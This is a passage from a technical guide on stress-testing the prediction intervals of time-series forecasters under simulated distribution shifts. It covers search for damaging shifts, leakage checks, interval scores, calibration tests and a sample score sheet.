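| 1.2 | 0.0377 | 183 | 183 | 17.0% | 13 |
| 1.5 | 0.220 | 31 | 31 | 27.3% | 5 |
| 2 | 0.807 | 9 | 9 | 41.1% | 3 |

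A rise of 12% does about eight times as much damage as a doubling. It adds only 4.2 percentage points to the miss rate, but the alarm comes just before the end of the stream, so the extra misses accumulate over 498 steps to about 21. A rise of 5% never triggers the alarm, but its extra misses are so rare that they total fewer than 21.

These figures exaggerate the contrast, because Lorden's formula is a poor approximation when the shift is small and *A* is only 1,000. A finer approximation, which treats the detector's score as a continuous random walk, gives delays of about 130 steps for the 12% rise and 6 steps for the doubling. The extra misses are then between 5 and 6 for any rise between 5% and 12%, and about 2 for a doubling. Small shifts still do the most damage, about three times as much as a doubling.

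Which shift does most damage also depends on how damage is measured. A user who can tolerate scattered misses but not several in a row would be harmed more by the doubling, which makes 41% of outcomes miss until the alarm. The tester has to choose the measure before the search starts, because the search will find the worst shift for that measure only.

### Timing changes to match the forecaster's lag

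An adversary allowed to change the distribution repeatedly can do far more harm. Suppose the standard deviation alternates between 1 and 2 every *L* steps, and the forecaster's intervals are always right for the distribution *L* steps earlier. When the standard deviation is 2, the interval is plus or minus 1.645 and coverage is 59%, and when it is 1, the interval is plus or minus 3.29 and coverage is 99.9%. Overall coverage is 79%.

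The lagging intervals have an average width of 4.93. A forecaster that never adapted, and used a constant interval of that width, would do better, covering 88% of outcomes.

This can happen to a forecaster that refits every 50 steps on the latest 50 errors. If the standard deviation changes on the same dates as the refits, each refit produces the right interval for the segment that has just ended. After a single doubling, the forecaster has about 16 extra misses before its next refit. If the standard deviation alternates for the remaining 500 steps, the forecaster has about 78 extra misses in the five segments where it is doubled. Smaller errors in the calm segments lead to fewer misses there, but this offsets less than a third of the extra misses.

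Faster or slower alternation does less harm. With changes every 25 steps, each refit uses equal numbers of small and large errors and produces an interval of plus or minus 2.61, with overall coverage of 90%. With changes every 200 steps, the interval is out of date only a quarter of the time, and overall coverage is 87%. Alternation does the most damage when its timing matches the forecaster's lag, so an adversary with access to the refitting schedule has a large advantage. A budget that limits the size of shifts but not their number does not remove this advantage.

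### Budgets expressed as a distance

A tester can allow every distribution within some distance of the original, instead of listing what may change. Statisticians call this set of distributions an ambiguity set. It includes changes the tester would not have thought of, but many of them may be strange.

Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, use a set with two limits. The adversary may move every outcome by up to ε, which they call a local perturbation (such as small sensor errors), and then move up to a share ρ of the outcomes any distance, which they call a global perturbation (such as a change in the population). They also show that such a set for the data becomes a set of the same kind for the forecaster's errors, so the tester can work with one number per step however complicated the data are.

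Let *F(q)* be the share of the old errors whose absolute size is at most *q*. The adversary does best by pushing all errors outwards by ε and then moving a share ρ of those still inside the interval to somewhere outside it. The worst coverage of an interval of plus or minus *q* is therefore

F(q − ε) − ρ.

In the running example, with ε = 0.2 and ρ = 0.05, the old interval's worst-case coverage is 80%. To guarantee 90% coverage, the forecaster needs an interval of plus or minus 2.16, which is 31% wider than the interval needed if the distribution doesn't shift.

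A set large enough to include a doubling of the standard deviation is much less useful. With ε = 0, it needs a ρ of about 0.32, so it also includes distributions that move 32% of outcomes arbitrarily far away, and only infinite intervals can guarantee 90% coverage. If the budget instead allowed the standard deviation to at most double, intervals of plus or minus 3.29 would be enough.

Limiting the Kullback-Leibler divergence *K* gives a set of shifts that are all at least as hard to detect as some reference shift. Doubling the standard deviation reduces the old interval's coverage to 59%, but the worst distribution with the same *K* reduces it to 38%. That distribution draws 62% of errors from the old distribution's tails, beyond ±1.645, and the rest from the middle. By Lorden's formula, the detection delay is nine steps for both shifts, but more outcomes fall outside the interval during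 those steps under the worst distribution. However, Aolaritei and colleagues point out that divergence limits of this kind exclude any outcome that was impossible before the shift. For instance, if an electricity meter has never read exactly zero, the set can't include a failure that makes it read zero.

Another option is to limit the likelihood ratio, which is an outcome's new probability density divided by its old one. If the ratio never exceeds 2, a miss rate of 10% can at most double, and an interval of plus or minus 1.96, which misses 5% of outcomes before the shift, still guarantees 90% coverage. *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects* (2021) proves a coverage guarantee for shifts within such limits, and a bound on the shortfall if the real shift exceeds them. Doubling the standard deviation exceeds any fixed limit, because the ratio grows without bound as errors get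 larger, reaching about 200 for an error of 4.

*Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) shows that when only the inputs change, a forecaster can have exact coverage under every shift in a class described by a finite number of parameters, such as all changes in the mix of a fixed list of groups. Exact coverage is impossible for classes that need infinitely many parameters, but the paper gives a way to estimate the coverage errors.

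These guarantees all show how wide an interval has to be if the forecaster never learns about the shift. Aolaritei and colleagues leave forecasts made in sequence to future work. A tester who wants to measure adaptation still has to run the forecaster on streams.

### Searching by trial

If a shift has only a few parameters, the tester can try every combination on a grid. Ten values of the standard deviation, ten dates and five speeds make 500 shifts. Testing each shift on 100 sets of random draws, with 1,000 steps per set, requires 50 million forecasts. ACI can produce these quickly, but TimesFM would take more than five weeks at the speed Bishi and colleagues measured.

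Random search often takes less computation. If the tester draws 60 shifts at random from the budget, there is a 95% chance that at least one is among the worst 5%, however many parameters there are. A search program could randomly draw the settings already available in SynForecast, the library by Sprangers and colleagues. These settings control whether the shifts change the level, trend, variance or a mixture of these, as well as how many shifts there are, where they occur and how large they are.

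Evolutionary search concentrates on promising areas. Kang, Hyndman and Li (2019), in *GRATIS*, use it to generate series with chosen features, such as a strong trend or a large jump in variance. Their generator is a mixture autoregressive model, which produces each value from one of several autoregressive processes chosen at random. The search works in four steps:

1. Start with a population of random parameter settings.
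2. Simulate a series from each setting and measure its distance from the target features.
3. Combine and slightly alter the best settings to make a new population.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the series closest to the target.

An earlier method evolved every value of the series separately and took about 22,000 seconds to produce 100 series of 100 values. Evolving the generator's parameters instead is about 40 times faster on a similar task. With this approach, the time to produce 100 series ranged from 40 seconds for short annual series with four target features to about an hour for long weekly series with eight.

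To use this method to find damaging shifts, the tester replaces the distance from the target with the number of extra misses. Kang and colleagues keep the single best series because they want a series with particular features. In a stress test, the worst series may be damaging because of unlucky draws, so the tester should instead keep the parameters and score them on many series.

### Searching with a local approximation

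Thams and colleagues avoid most of the trial and error by estimating the effect of small shifts from unshifted data. Let δ be a list of numbers that describes the shift, with δ = 0 for no shift. They approximate the model's average loss under the shift as

loss(δ) ≈ loss(0) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where *g* contains the slopes of the loss at δ = 0 and *H* its curvatures. For the shifts they consider, they can estimate both from covariances in the original data, without simulating any shifted data. They then find the δ that maximizes the approximation within a limit on the length of δ, a problem that standard algorithms solve quickly even when the approximation has both peaks and valleys.

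They tested this on a classifier that predicts gender from artificial photographs of faces. The adversary could change 31 numbers that control how often attributes such as baldness and lipstick occur together. Because a program made the faces, they could check every predicted worst case by generating new images from the shifted distribution.

Accuracy was 91.2% without a shift. It fell to 87.4% on average under the shifts that the approximation found, and to 88.9% under those found by importance sampling, which reweights the original data to imitate a shift. The approximation found the more damaging shift in 96 of 100 simulations, and took 0.01 seconds on average, compared with 2.14 for importance sampling. One typical shift did more damage than any of 400 random shifts of the same size. Allowing shifts four times as large increased the average drop in accuracy from about 4 to 23 percentage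 points.

The approximation gets worse as the shift grows. In the running example, it is applied to the old interval's miss rate as a function of the logarithm of the standard deviation. When the standard deviation rises by 20%, the approximation gives a miss rate of 17.1%, close to the true 17.0%. When the standard deviation doubles, it gives 47% instead of 41%, and when it triples, 82% instead of 58%.

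Adaptation is a more serious problem. Near δ = 0, the detector-based forecaster described above has no time to react, so its extra misses increase with the size of the shift. A search that extrapolates from there would choose the largest shift allowed, which is among the least damaging. Following the slope in small steps would work better, but a tiny change in the standard deviation usually leaves the number of misses on fixed random draws unchanged, so there is no slope to follow. The tester would need a smoother measure of damage, such as the interval score, or a search method that only compares miss totals.

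### Learning which conditions cause failure

A search can also reveal general patterns in where a forecaster fails. MAST (meta-learning and data augmentation for stress testing) trains a second model to predict from a series' features whether the forecaster will fail on it.

Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues introduced the method in *Meta-learning and Data Augmentation for Stress Testing Forecasting Models* (2024), using 49,794 monthly series. They trained a forecaster based on decision trees and measured its error on the last 12 months of each series. They labelled the 10% of series with the largest errors as failures, then trained a classifier to predict the labels from 42 features of the earlier data, including trend and entropy. Because failures were rare, they created artificial failures by interpolating between the features of real ones.

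They scored the classifier by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Series | AUC without artificial examples | AUC with the better kind of artificial examples |
|---|---|---|
| M3 (1,428 series) | 0.516 | 0.728 |
| M4 (48,000 series) | 0.566 | 0.713 |
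| Tourism (366 series) | 0.730 | 0.787 |

The artificial examples improved performance from close to guessing to moderate skill on two of the three collections. On M3, linearity was the most informative feature, and series with low linearity were more likely to be failures.

The later paper *Mast* (Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to 97,829 series in six collections and to the forecaster's prediction intervals. It distinguishes large errors, high uncertainty, and "hubris", a combination of large errors and low uncertainty. The software paper *MASTFM* (Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues, 2025) defines hubris as an error above one threshold and an uncertainty below another, with both thresholds set at percentiles of the forecaster's own results. It also reports that artificial series generally helped the classifier more than artificial features did.

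Hubris is close to what a test of intervals is meant to detect, but its thresholds are percentiles, so even an excellent forecaster's worst 10% of errors count as large. The classifier also finds only associations, so low linearity may occur alongside the cause of the errors without being the cause.

MAST can't predict the effect of an injected shift from the earlier data, because those data contain no sign of it. A tester could instead run the forecaster on a few hundred streams with random shifts, label the streams where it misses the deadline, and train the classifier to predict those labels from the shifts' parameters. The classifier's predictions would show which shifts within the budget are likely to cause failures. For example, failures might be common for rises of 10% to 30% and rare above 50%. The tester could then run the next round mostly on shifts for which the classifier is least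 certain.

### One search in full

The following search combines random trials with gradual refinement. It uses the running example's budget, so each shift has a date, a new standard deviation and a speed.

```
DAMAGE(shift, seeds):
    for each seed:
        run the forecaster on the control stream
        run it on the shifted stream with the same draws
        extra = misses on shifted stream - misses on control
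    return the average of extra

SEARCH:
    draw 60 random shifts from the budget
    score each with DAMAGE(shift, seeds 1 to 20)
    keep the 6 with the highest scores
    repeat 5 times:
        make 4 slightly altered copies of each kept shift
        replace any copy that breaks the budget
        score the copies with DAMAGE(copy, seeds 1 to 20)
        keep the 6 highest-scoring shifts so far
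    worst = the shift with the highest score

FINAL SCORE:
    report DAMAGE(worst, seeds 1001 to 1200)
```

The search tries 180 shifts. The search and the final score together take about 4 million forecasts, including the controls, compared with 50 million for the grid. The tester runs the controls only once per seed. The search can still miss the worst shift, especially if the damage is confined to a narrow range of dates. Running it again from a different starting population gives some idea of how often that happens.

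The final score uses new seeds because the search picks the shift with the worst score, and that score is partly bad luck. Suppose each of the 180 shifts causes 21 extra misses on average, as a 12% rise does when a fixed-width interval never corrects for it. The number measured on a single pair of streams has a standard deviation of about 4.5. If the tester scores each shift on one pair with its own draws, the highest score will be about 33 on average, or about 24 with 20 pairs per shift. The average over new draws doesn't have this bias because those draws weren't used to choose the shift.

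Importance sampling had a large bias in the experiment by Thams and colleagues. At the shifts it chose as worst, it estimated an average accuracy of 82.1%, but accuracy on newly generated images was 88.9%. The predicted fall was about four times the real one. The researchers suggest that the search tended to select shifts where its estimates were least reliable, which would also explain why it found less damaging shifts than the approximation did.

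A search finds the worst shift for one forecaster, but that shift may barely affect another. *Modelradar*, which compares 24 forecasting methods under different conditions, found that the neural network PatchTST was the most accurate overall but that classical methods such as ETS and Theta performed notably better on anomalies. To compare forecasters fairly, the tester can run a separate search for each one, with the same budget and number of trials, and then test every forecaster on all the shifts found.

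## Running the forecaster and scoring its response

Once the streams are ready, the tester runs the forecaster on each one and scores its intervals. The tester has to keep information about the future away from the forecaster during the run, and score the intervals in a way that separates the forecaster's response to the shift from chance.

### Warm-up, refits and tuning

A forecaster's intervals are unreliable until it has some past errors to base them on. The tester can generate a few hundred extra calm steps before step 1, run the forecaster on them, and leave them out of the scores. When comparing forecasters, the tester should start scoring them all at the same step, since leaving out one forecaster's worst early intervals would give it an unfair advantage.

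The written plan should include the dates of any refits and the data each refit uses, because both can affect the result. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (Fang, 2026) refits a regression at every step, but it uses the latest 1,000 observations only to measure the regression's errors and trains on the 1,000 before those. For the first 1,000 steps after a shift, the regression therefore trains only on data from before the shift, and only the width of the interval can respond.

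The tester should tune the forecaster on different streams from those used to score it. If the tester chooses ACI's step size on the test streams, the choice already contains information about the shift. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data*, tuned their methods on ten sets of random draws and evaluated them on 100 others. For recorded data, they tuned on the first quarter of each series and scored the rest. The plan should also list the shifts in the tuning streams, because they can determine how fast the forecaster adapts. Tuning on streams with large shifts favours a larger step size than tuning on calm ones.

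### Releasing outcomes and checking for leaks

The test program should release each outcome only when a real user would know it. If outcomes arrive 20 steps late, the error at step 501 can't affect any interval before step 522, so the tester should add 20 steps to the deadline.

A tester can easily leak information about later steps by accident, for example by dividing each stream by its standard deviation over all 1,000 steps and giving the forecaster that standard deviation. In the running example it is 1.58. A forecaster that assumes its errors have this standard deviation would issue intervals of plus or minus 2.60 from step 1, long before any of the larger errors occur.

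Opoku and Banahene check for leaks of future data by calculating the interval for a chosen step twice, once on the original stream and once on a copy in which unrelated values replace the outcome at that step and everything after it. The program recalculates all the forecasts and inputs for the copy. If the interval depends only on the past, the two intervals will be identical bit for bit.

They ran 630 of these checks on ten interval methods and three types of stream, including steps at which the forecasting model refits, and none failed. They also ran the check on a deliberately leaky forecaster that uses the outcome as its forecast, and the check detected the leak. Without this control, the 630 passes could mean that the check never detects anything.

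Comparing the control and shifted streams up to step 501 performs the same check for only one date. Neither check can detect whether the tester chose the settings after seeing the results, or whether a pre-trained model has memorized the data.

### What happened to the earlier results

Opoku and Banahene did their study to re-examine their own method, DASC, which combines ACI with information about the mix of fast and slow fluctuations in recent data. It gives more weight to past errors from periods with a similar mix, and drops old errors when the mix changes.

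In an earlier preprint, the researchers had reported that DASC's intervals were 28% narrower than ACI's for household electricity demand and 42% narrower for hourly temperatures. Both gains came from using different point forecasts. The program had centred DASC's intervals on the value from the previous hour, and ACI's on the value from 24 hours earlier. When the researchers centred both on the value from 24 hours earlier, DASC's advantage fell to 0.0% for electricity and 0.9% for temperature.

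A leakage check would not have caught this, because both forecasts used only past data. The preprint's definition of "recent data" did include the outcome the method was trying to predict. The code didn't have this leak, but the error in the definition invalidated the proof of coverage.

The preprint's theorem on long-run coverage was also false. ACI's guarantee holds only if ACI issues infinite or empty intervals when its working level leaves the range 0 to 1, but the experiments kept the level between 0.01 and 0.35. If the data never change and every interval contains the outcome, the level rises to 0.35 and stays there, and coverage remains at 100%.

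In the new study, DASC's intervals were wider than ACI's in all 24 simulated comparisons, by 0.3% to 3.3%. Those comparisons used a tuned step size for ACI and a fixed one for DASC. After the researchers tuned both, DASC's intervals were still 0.3% wider on average. This negative result is more convincing because the researchers had a reason to favor DASC, their own method.

They also measured how much several set-up choices can change the results on recorded data. The centring figures are for DASC, and the others are for ACI.

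| Choice | Change in width | Change in coverage (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Centre the interval on a different point forecast | −41% to −28% | +0.3 to +7.0 |
| Use a step size of 0.015 instead of the tuned one | −2% to +10% | −0.6 to +1.1 |
| Stop adding new calibration errors when scoring starts | −27% to 0% | −10.2 to +0.1 |
| Keep half as many calibration errors | 0% to +3% | −0.2 to +0.5 |

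A tester comparing ways to set interval width should give every method the same point forecasts and the same opportunity for tuning. Someone choosing between complete forecasters can let the point forecasts differ, but shouldn't then attribute narrower intervals to the method that sets the width.

### Coverage at each step since the shift

The most informative result is a curve of coverage against the number of steps since the shift. The first point is the share of streams in which the interval for step 501 contains the outcome, the second is the share for step 502, and so on. Averaging along each stream instead would mix results from different distances from the shift.

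The depth of the dip is the gap between 90% and the lowest point on the curve. If the standard deviation doubles suddenly and without warning, any forecaster whose interval was correct before the shift has 59% coverage at step 501, so its dip is at least 31 percentage points deep. For sudden shifts, the depth therefore mostly reflects the size of the shift. It is more useful for gradual shifts, because a forecaster that adapts quickly can keep up and avoid a deep dip.

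Noise also biases the lowest point downwards. With 100 streams, each point on the curve has a standard error of 3 percentage points, and the lowest of 500 points would be about 80% even for a forecaster whose true coverage is always 90%. The number of extra misses is more reliable because it adds up the shortfall over the whole period. A forecaster that keeps its old interval for 50 steps has about 16 extra misses.

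To measure the adaptation lag, the tester finds the step at which the curve returns to within the tolerance and stays there for a set period, such as 20 steps. Requiring it to stay there prevents a single lucky point from counting as a recovery.

The lag of the average curve can differ from the average lag. Suppose a forecaster recovers after 5 steps in half of the streams and after 95 in the other half. Its average lag is 50 steps, but average coverage stays at about 75% from step 6 to step 95, so the curve's lag is 95 steps. A user who runs the forecaster once will see a lag of either 5 or 95 steps, so the spread of lags is also worth reporting. Lorden's bound is about average delays, so to compare against it, the tester needs the average time until the first interval of at least plus or minus 2.88.

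### Width and false widening

Two forecasters with the same coverage curve may produce intervals of very different widths, so the tester also divides the forecaster's average width at each step by the oracle's. A ratio of 1.2 means the intervals are 20% wider than they need to be. If the standard deviation doubles, the ratio should fall to 0.5 at step 501 and then return to about 1.

A few infinite intervals make the average width infinite, and leaving them out makes the forecaster look better than it is. Opoku and Banahene count them separately and, when comparing two methods, leave the same steps out of both averages. The median width is another option, but it doesn't show that there are infinite intervals if they make up less than half of the total.

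For false widening, the tester can report the average width on the control stream relative to the oracle's 3.29, and the average number of steps before the forecaster issues an interval of at least plus or minus 2.88. Intervals that are always 10% too wide raise the average width but never reach that threshold. A forecaster that usually gets the width right but occasionally doubles it does reach the threshold, though its average width may still be close to the oracle's.

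### The interval score

It is useful to have a single figure that penalizes both misses and unnecessary width. For a 90% interval from *l* to *u* and an outcome *y*, the interval score is

(u − l) + 20 × (l − y) if y is below l,

(u − l) + 20 × (y − u) if y is above u,

and simply u − l if the interval contains the outcome. Lower scores are better. The factor of 20 is 2 divided by the target miss rate of 0.1, so it would be 40 for a 95% interval.

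Suppose the error at step 503 is 2.2. An interval of plus or minus 1.645 misses by 0.555 and scores 3.29 + 20 × 0.555 = 14.39. An interval of plus or minus 3.29 contains the error, so its score is its width, 6.58.

With a factor of 20, the forecaster gets the best score on average by issuing the correct interval. Making an interval slightly wider, by a distance *h* on each side, adds 2*h* to its width but reduces the penalty by 20*h* whenever the outcome falls outside. These two effects cancel on average when the miss rate is 10%. Widening the interval lowers the expected score if the miss rate is above 10%, and narrowing it does so if the miss rate is below 10%.

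The table shows expected scores for four forecasters in the running example. All figures are averages per step.

| Forecaster | Steps 1–500 | Steps 501–550 | Steps 551–1,000 | All 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 4.13 | 8.25 | 8.25 | 6.19 |
| Keeps the old interval for 50 steps, then uses the correct one | 4.13 | 12.53 | 8.25 | 6.40 |
| Always plus or minus 3.29 | 6.58 | 8.25 | 8.25 | 7.42 |
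| Always plus or minus 1.645 | 4.13 | 12.53 | 12.53 | 8.33 |

The score ranks the forecasters sensibly, but the lag has little effect on the average over all 1,000 steps. A delay of 50 steps raises that average by only 3.5%, from 6.19 to 6.40. The average score from a single run has a standard error of about 0.17, so the difference of 0.21 could easily be chance. Comparing the forecaster with the oracle on the same draws reduces the standard error to about 0.08. In the 50 steps after the shift, the forecaster's score is 52% higher than the oracle's, so the tester should report that period separately.

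The pooled score also implies a trade-off between lag and interval width. A forecaster would have to keep its old interval for about 287 steps after the shift to score as badly as one whose intervals are always wide. Some users would prefer the wide intervals, especially those who could be ruined by a run of misses.

The interval score can still reveal problems that coverage and width hide. In the temperature data, Opoku and Banahene found that ACI's interval score was 28% worse if it received no new calibration errors, even though its intervals were 27% narrower. Coverage fell by 10 percentage points.

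In one simulated scenario, the data alternate between two regimes with different rhythms and amounts of noise. With a step size of 0.015, ACI covered 98% of outcomes in one regime and 81% in the other, so pooled coverage was 90%. With a tuned step size of 0.05, it covered 94% and 86%. Pooled coverage hardly changed, but the interval score improved from 4.39 to 4.01.

### Why rolling windows mislead

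Many people monitor a forecaster by calculating its coverage over the latest 100 steps. This is often the only option with a single recorded series, but averaging over that many steps obscures how coverage changes after a shift.

Suppose coverage falls to 59% for 20 steps and then returns to 90%. A 100-step window that includes the whole failure has an expected coverage of

(20 × 59% + 80 × 90%) / 100 = 84%.

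The window makes the failure look much milder and much longer than it was. The true lag is 20 steps, but all 20 bad steps stay in the window until 100 steps after the shift, so the window's expected coverage doesn't return to 85% until 104 steps after the shift.

Measured coverage can also be low by chance. Even if the true coverage is always 90%, the measured coverage in a 100-step window falls below 89% about 30% of the time. Shorter windows would reduce the blurring but increase the noise.

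Opoku and Banahene found signs of this delay in share prices. DASC covered only 75% of daily outcomes in January 2022, but a warning measure based on a simpler method's coverage over the previous 50 days ranked that month only 26th worst of 91. The measure ranked March among the nine worst months, although DASC's coverage had recovered to 91% by then.

### How many streams are enough

If true coverage is 90%, the share of hits at one step across *R* independent streams has a standard error of

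√(0.9 × 0.1 / R).

This is 3 percentage points for 100 streams and 1 point for 900. Reducing the error to 0.5 points would take 3,600 streams. With only 100, the tester can average each point on the curve with its neighbours, but this brings back some of the blurring of a rolling window. A five-step average is reasonable for a lag of about 50 steps, but not for a lag of 5.

Independent streams also make the standard error easy to calculate. A tester with one recorded series has to estimate it by resampling blocks of the series, and the estimate may depend on how the blocks are resampled. Opoku and Banahene repeated one set of comparisons between DASC and ACI with nine resampling seeds. In 19 of the 162 results, DASC's interval score appeared better by more than chance would explain.

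### Exact coverage

With a simulated stream, the tester can usually calculate each interval's exact coverage instead of counting hits. If the errors are normal, the formula that gave 59% for the old interval works for any other interval if its ends replace plus or minus 1.645. An interval of plus or minus 1.645 at step 501 has 59% coverage in every run, so one run is enough to establish that figure.

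Coverage generally still varies between streams because the forecaster has seen different errors in each. When nothing changes, the exact coverage of an interval based on the last 100 errors has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, compared with 30 points for a single hit or miss. Nine streams scored by exact coverage therefore give the same precision as 900 streams scored by counting hits.

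Exact coverage also gives the lag in each individual run, without any smoothing, but only if the generator's probabilities are known.

### The anytime-valid study

Fang uses exact miss rates to examine a stricter guarantee than ACI's. ACI controls the share of intervals that actually miss, while Fang's method is designed to keep the average probability of a miss below the target at every point in the run. This kind of guarantee is called "anytime-valid" because it holds no matter when someone chooses to stop the run.

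Fang proves that no method that issues only finite intervals can guarantee this for each interval separately when shifts are unlimited, because the data may shift at any step to a distribution far outside the interval.

The average miss rate can stay within the target after one such failure if it was low enough beforehand. With a target of 5%, a single guaranteed miss in the first 19 steps would push the average above the target, so the method has to start with infinite intervals. After that, it adds a safety margin to the miss count before applying ACI's update, and this margin widens the intervals.

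Fang tested the method on simulated streams of 10,000 steps, with 95% intervals and 500 repetitions. In the streams with shifts, the mean of the noise rises from 0 to 2 after step 4,000. After step 7,000, the mean returns to 0, the standard deviation rises from 1 to 3, and the effect of one input changes from 3 to −1. A control version has no shifts.

For each run, Fang recorded the peak of the average miss rate, calculated over either the run so far or the latest 500 steps. The table gives the median peak across all runs. The fixed-level method is ordinary conformal prediction with regularly updated calibration errors. Fang's method has a separate version for each kind of average.

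| Method | Average since the start: control | Average since the start: shifts | Latest 500 steps: control | Latest 500 steps: shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed level | 5.4% | 7.9% | 6.2% | 27.9% |
| ACI | 6.0% | 5.9% | 7.3% | 7.5% |
| Fang's method | 3.9% | 3.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Fang's method stayed below 5% in every run. Controlling the average since the start made the intervals moderately less useful. This version issued infinite intervals for 16% of the first 4,000 steps and 3% of the rest, and after the second shift its finite intervals were about 2% wider than ACI's. The version that controls the average over the latest 500 steps was practically useless because it issued infinite intervals 96% of the time.

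ACI's highest 500-step average was 7.5% with shifts, well above the target, but it was 7.3% in the control streams, which had no shifts. Most of the excess therefore comes from ACI's usual fluctuations, not from the shifts.

Fang's measures are averages over long periods and their highest values, so they do not show how long any method took to adapt. Fang could measure this by averaging the exact miss rates from the same simulations separately at each distance from the shift.

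After the second shift, an oracle given the new relationship would produce 95% intervals of width 11.76. ACI's median width was 14.75, or 25% more, and 2% of its intervals were infinite. ACI's intervals were wider partly because the regression needs 2,000 steps to replace all its old training data, so ACI had to cover larger errors than the oracle did.

### Formal tests for calibration that changes

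A tester who doesn't know the true distribution or the date of the shift can use a statistical test of calibration. Many such tests start from the probability the forecast gave to values at or below the actual outcome. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance that demand will be at most 4.4 gigawatts, and demand is exactly 4.4, this probability is 0.3. When the forecasts are correct, the probability is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1.

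*Conditional Predictive Density Evaluation in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi and Sekhposyan, 2013) points out that earlier tests assumed a stable process. They checked whether the probabilities forecast for values at or below each outcome were evenly spread on average, so a forecaster could pass if opposite errors in different periods cancelled out. The paper's test checks for an even spread at every date.

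The idea is easiest to see for misses. Let *S(k)* be the number of misses in the first *k* steps minus the expected number, which is 0.1*k* for 90% intervals. For a series of *n* steps, the test calculates

Q(k) = [S(k) − (k/n) × S(n)]² / n + S(n)² / n

for every possible date *k* and takes the largest value. The second part measures whether there were too many or too few misses overall. The first part measures whether they came disproportionately early or late. The full test does the same for every quantile of the forecast distribution, and a user can restrict it to the tails.

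In the running example, the forecaster that always issues plus or minus 2.61 misses about 100 times in 1,000 steps, which is the expected number, so *S(1,000)* is close to 0. But only about 5 of those misses occur in the first 500 steps, where we would expect 50. The difference of 45 is more than nine times the standard deviation that chance would produce, so the test would almost certainly detect the problem.

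Rossi and Sekhposyan applied their test to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists give probabilities for US inflation and growth. The test rejected the forecasts for both and showed that the errors had changed over time. For current-year inflation, it dated the change to the second quarter of 1979, close to when Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve and monetary policy changed substantially.

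The test is less useful for short failures. If a forecaster keeps its old interval for 50 steps after a shift and uses the correct interval the rest of the time, its 16 extra misses put the total only about 1.6 standard deviations above its expected value. The timing of the misses is no more unusual, so the test would often fail to detect the problem in a single run. A tester who knows when the shift happened can check those 50 steps directly, where 16 extra misses put the count more than seven standard deviations above the expected five.

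Testing whether a forecaster is calibrated at every step is also of little use in a simulation, because the tester already knows that it isn't calibrated after an unannounced shift. The tester needs to know how large the miscalibration is and how long it lasts, which the test does not measure.

### Checking after every step

Ordinary tests are designed for a tester who looks at the results once. A tester who checks after every outcome and stops at the first significant result will eventually reject almost any forecaster. A confidence sequence avoids this problem because its limits hold at all steps simultaneously with a stated probability.

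One of the sequences that Fang uses also works for testing a forecaster. After *n* intervals, the number of misses exceeds the sum of their true probabilities by at most

√(2V × ln(√(V/r) / (2d) + 1)), where V = n/4 + r.

The chance that this limit ever fails is at most *d*, however the data shift. The constant *r* determines the sample sizes at which the limit is tightest, and Fang sets it to 20.

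With *d* = 0.05, the limit is 44 more misses than expected after 1,000 intervals. A tester who checks only once, at the end, would need to allow for only about 16. The limit is larger because it allows for checks at any time and because it assumes the largest possible variance for each miss.

The method can still detect a large failure quickly. If the tester starts counting at step 501 and the forecaster never widens its interval, the forecaster accumulates about 0.31 extra misses per step, and the total exceeds the limit after about 40 steps. The tester can then conclude that the forecaster's average miss rate since the shift has been above 10%. The method would be useful for monitoring a forecaster in practice, but in a simulation with known probabilities, the tester can get the answer at step 501 by computing exact coverage.

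### A sample score sheet

The score sheet below applies the measures to the running example, using the pass mark set earlier with its lenient deadline of 43 steps.

The four forecasters are idealized. One keeps the old interval for 15 steps after the shift and another for 50, and both then switch directly to the correct interval. The third always issues ±3.29 and the fourth ±1.645. For real forecasters, the tester would also report a standard error for each figure and the spread of lags, and fill in a separate sheet for each shift in the design.

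| Measure | Pass mark | Switches after 15 steps | Switches after 50 steps | Always wide | Never widens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Control stream** | | | | | |
| Coverage | – | 90% | 90% | 99.9% | 90% |
| Width relative to the oracle | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| False alarms per 1,000 steps | At most 1 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| **Shifted stream** | | | | | |
| Coverage at step 501 | – | 59% | 59% | 90% | 59% |
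| Adaptation lag (steps) | At most 43 | 15 | 50 | 0 | Over 500 |
| Extra misses after the shift | – | 5 | 16 | 0 | 155 |
| Width relative to the oracle after the deadline | 0.90 to 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Infinite intervals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interval score, 50 steps after the shift (oracle: 8.25) | – | 9.54 | 12.53 | 8.25 | 12.53 |
| Interval score, all steps (oracle: 6.19) | – | 6.25 | 6.40 | 7.42 | 8.33 |
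| Pooled coverage | – | 89.5% | 88.4% | 95% | 75% |
| **Result** | | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |

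## What published simulation tests have found

Most published tests with simulated shifts evaluate ACI and related online conformal methods. Like the running example, they usually use 90% intervals and a sudden change at a known step. But they mainly report pooled coverage, which is a poor measure of how quickly a method adapts to the change.

The studies describe their generators, so we can often calculate the oracle's width and sometimes estimate the lag. The estimates below are rough and, as before, replace random errors with their average effects.

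### Changes in spread

The oldest test, and the closest to the running example, is in *AdaptiveConformal* (Susmann, Chambaz and Josse, 2023), which introduced a software package and used it to compare four methods. Two of them, AgACI and FACI (an early version of DtACI), combine copies of ACI with different step sizes. The third, SF-OGD, adjusts the half-width directly, in steps that shrink as the run goes on. The fourth, SAOCP, combines many short-lived copies of SF-OGD.

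Each stream had 500 steps. The point forecast was always right on average, and the standard deviation of the errors rose from 0.2 to 0.7 after step 250. The researchers generated 50 such streams and 50 control streams, and scored the methods from step 51 at nominal levels of 80%, 90% and 95%.

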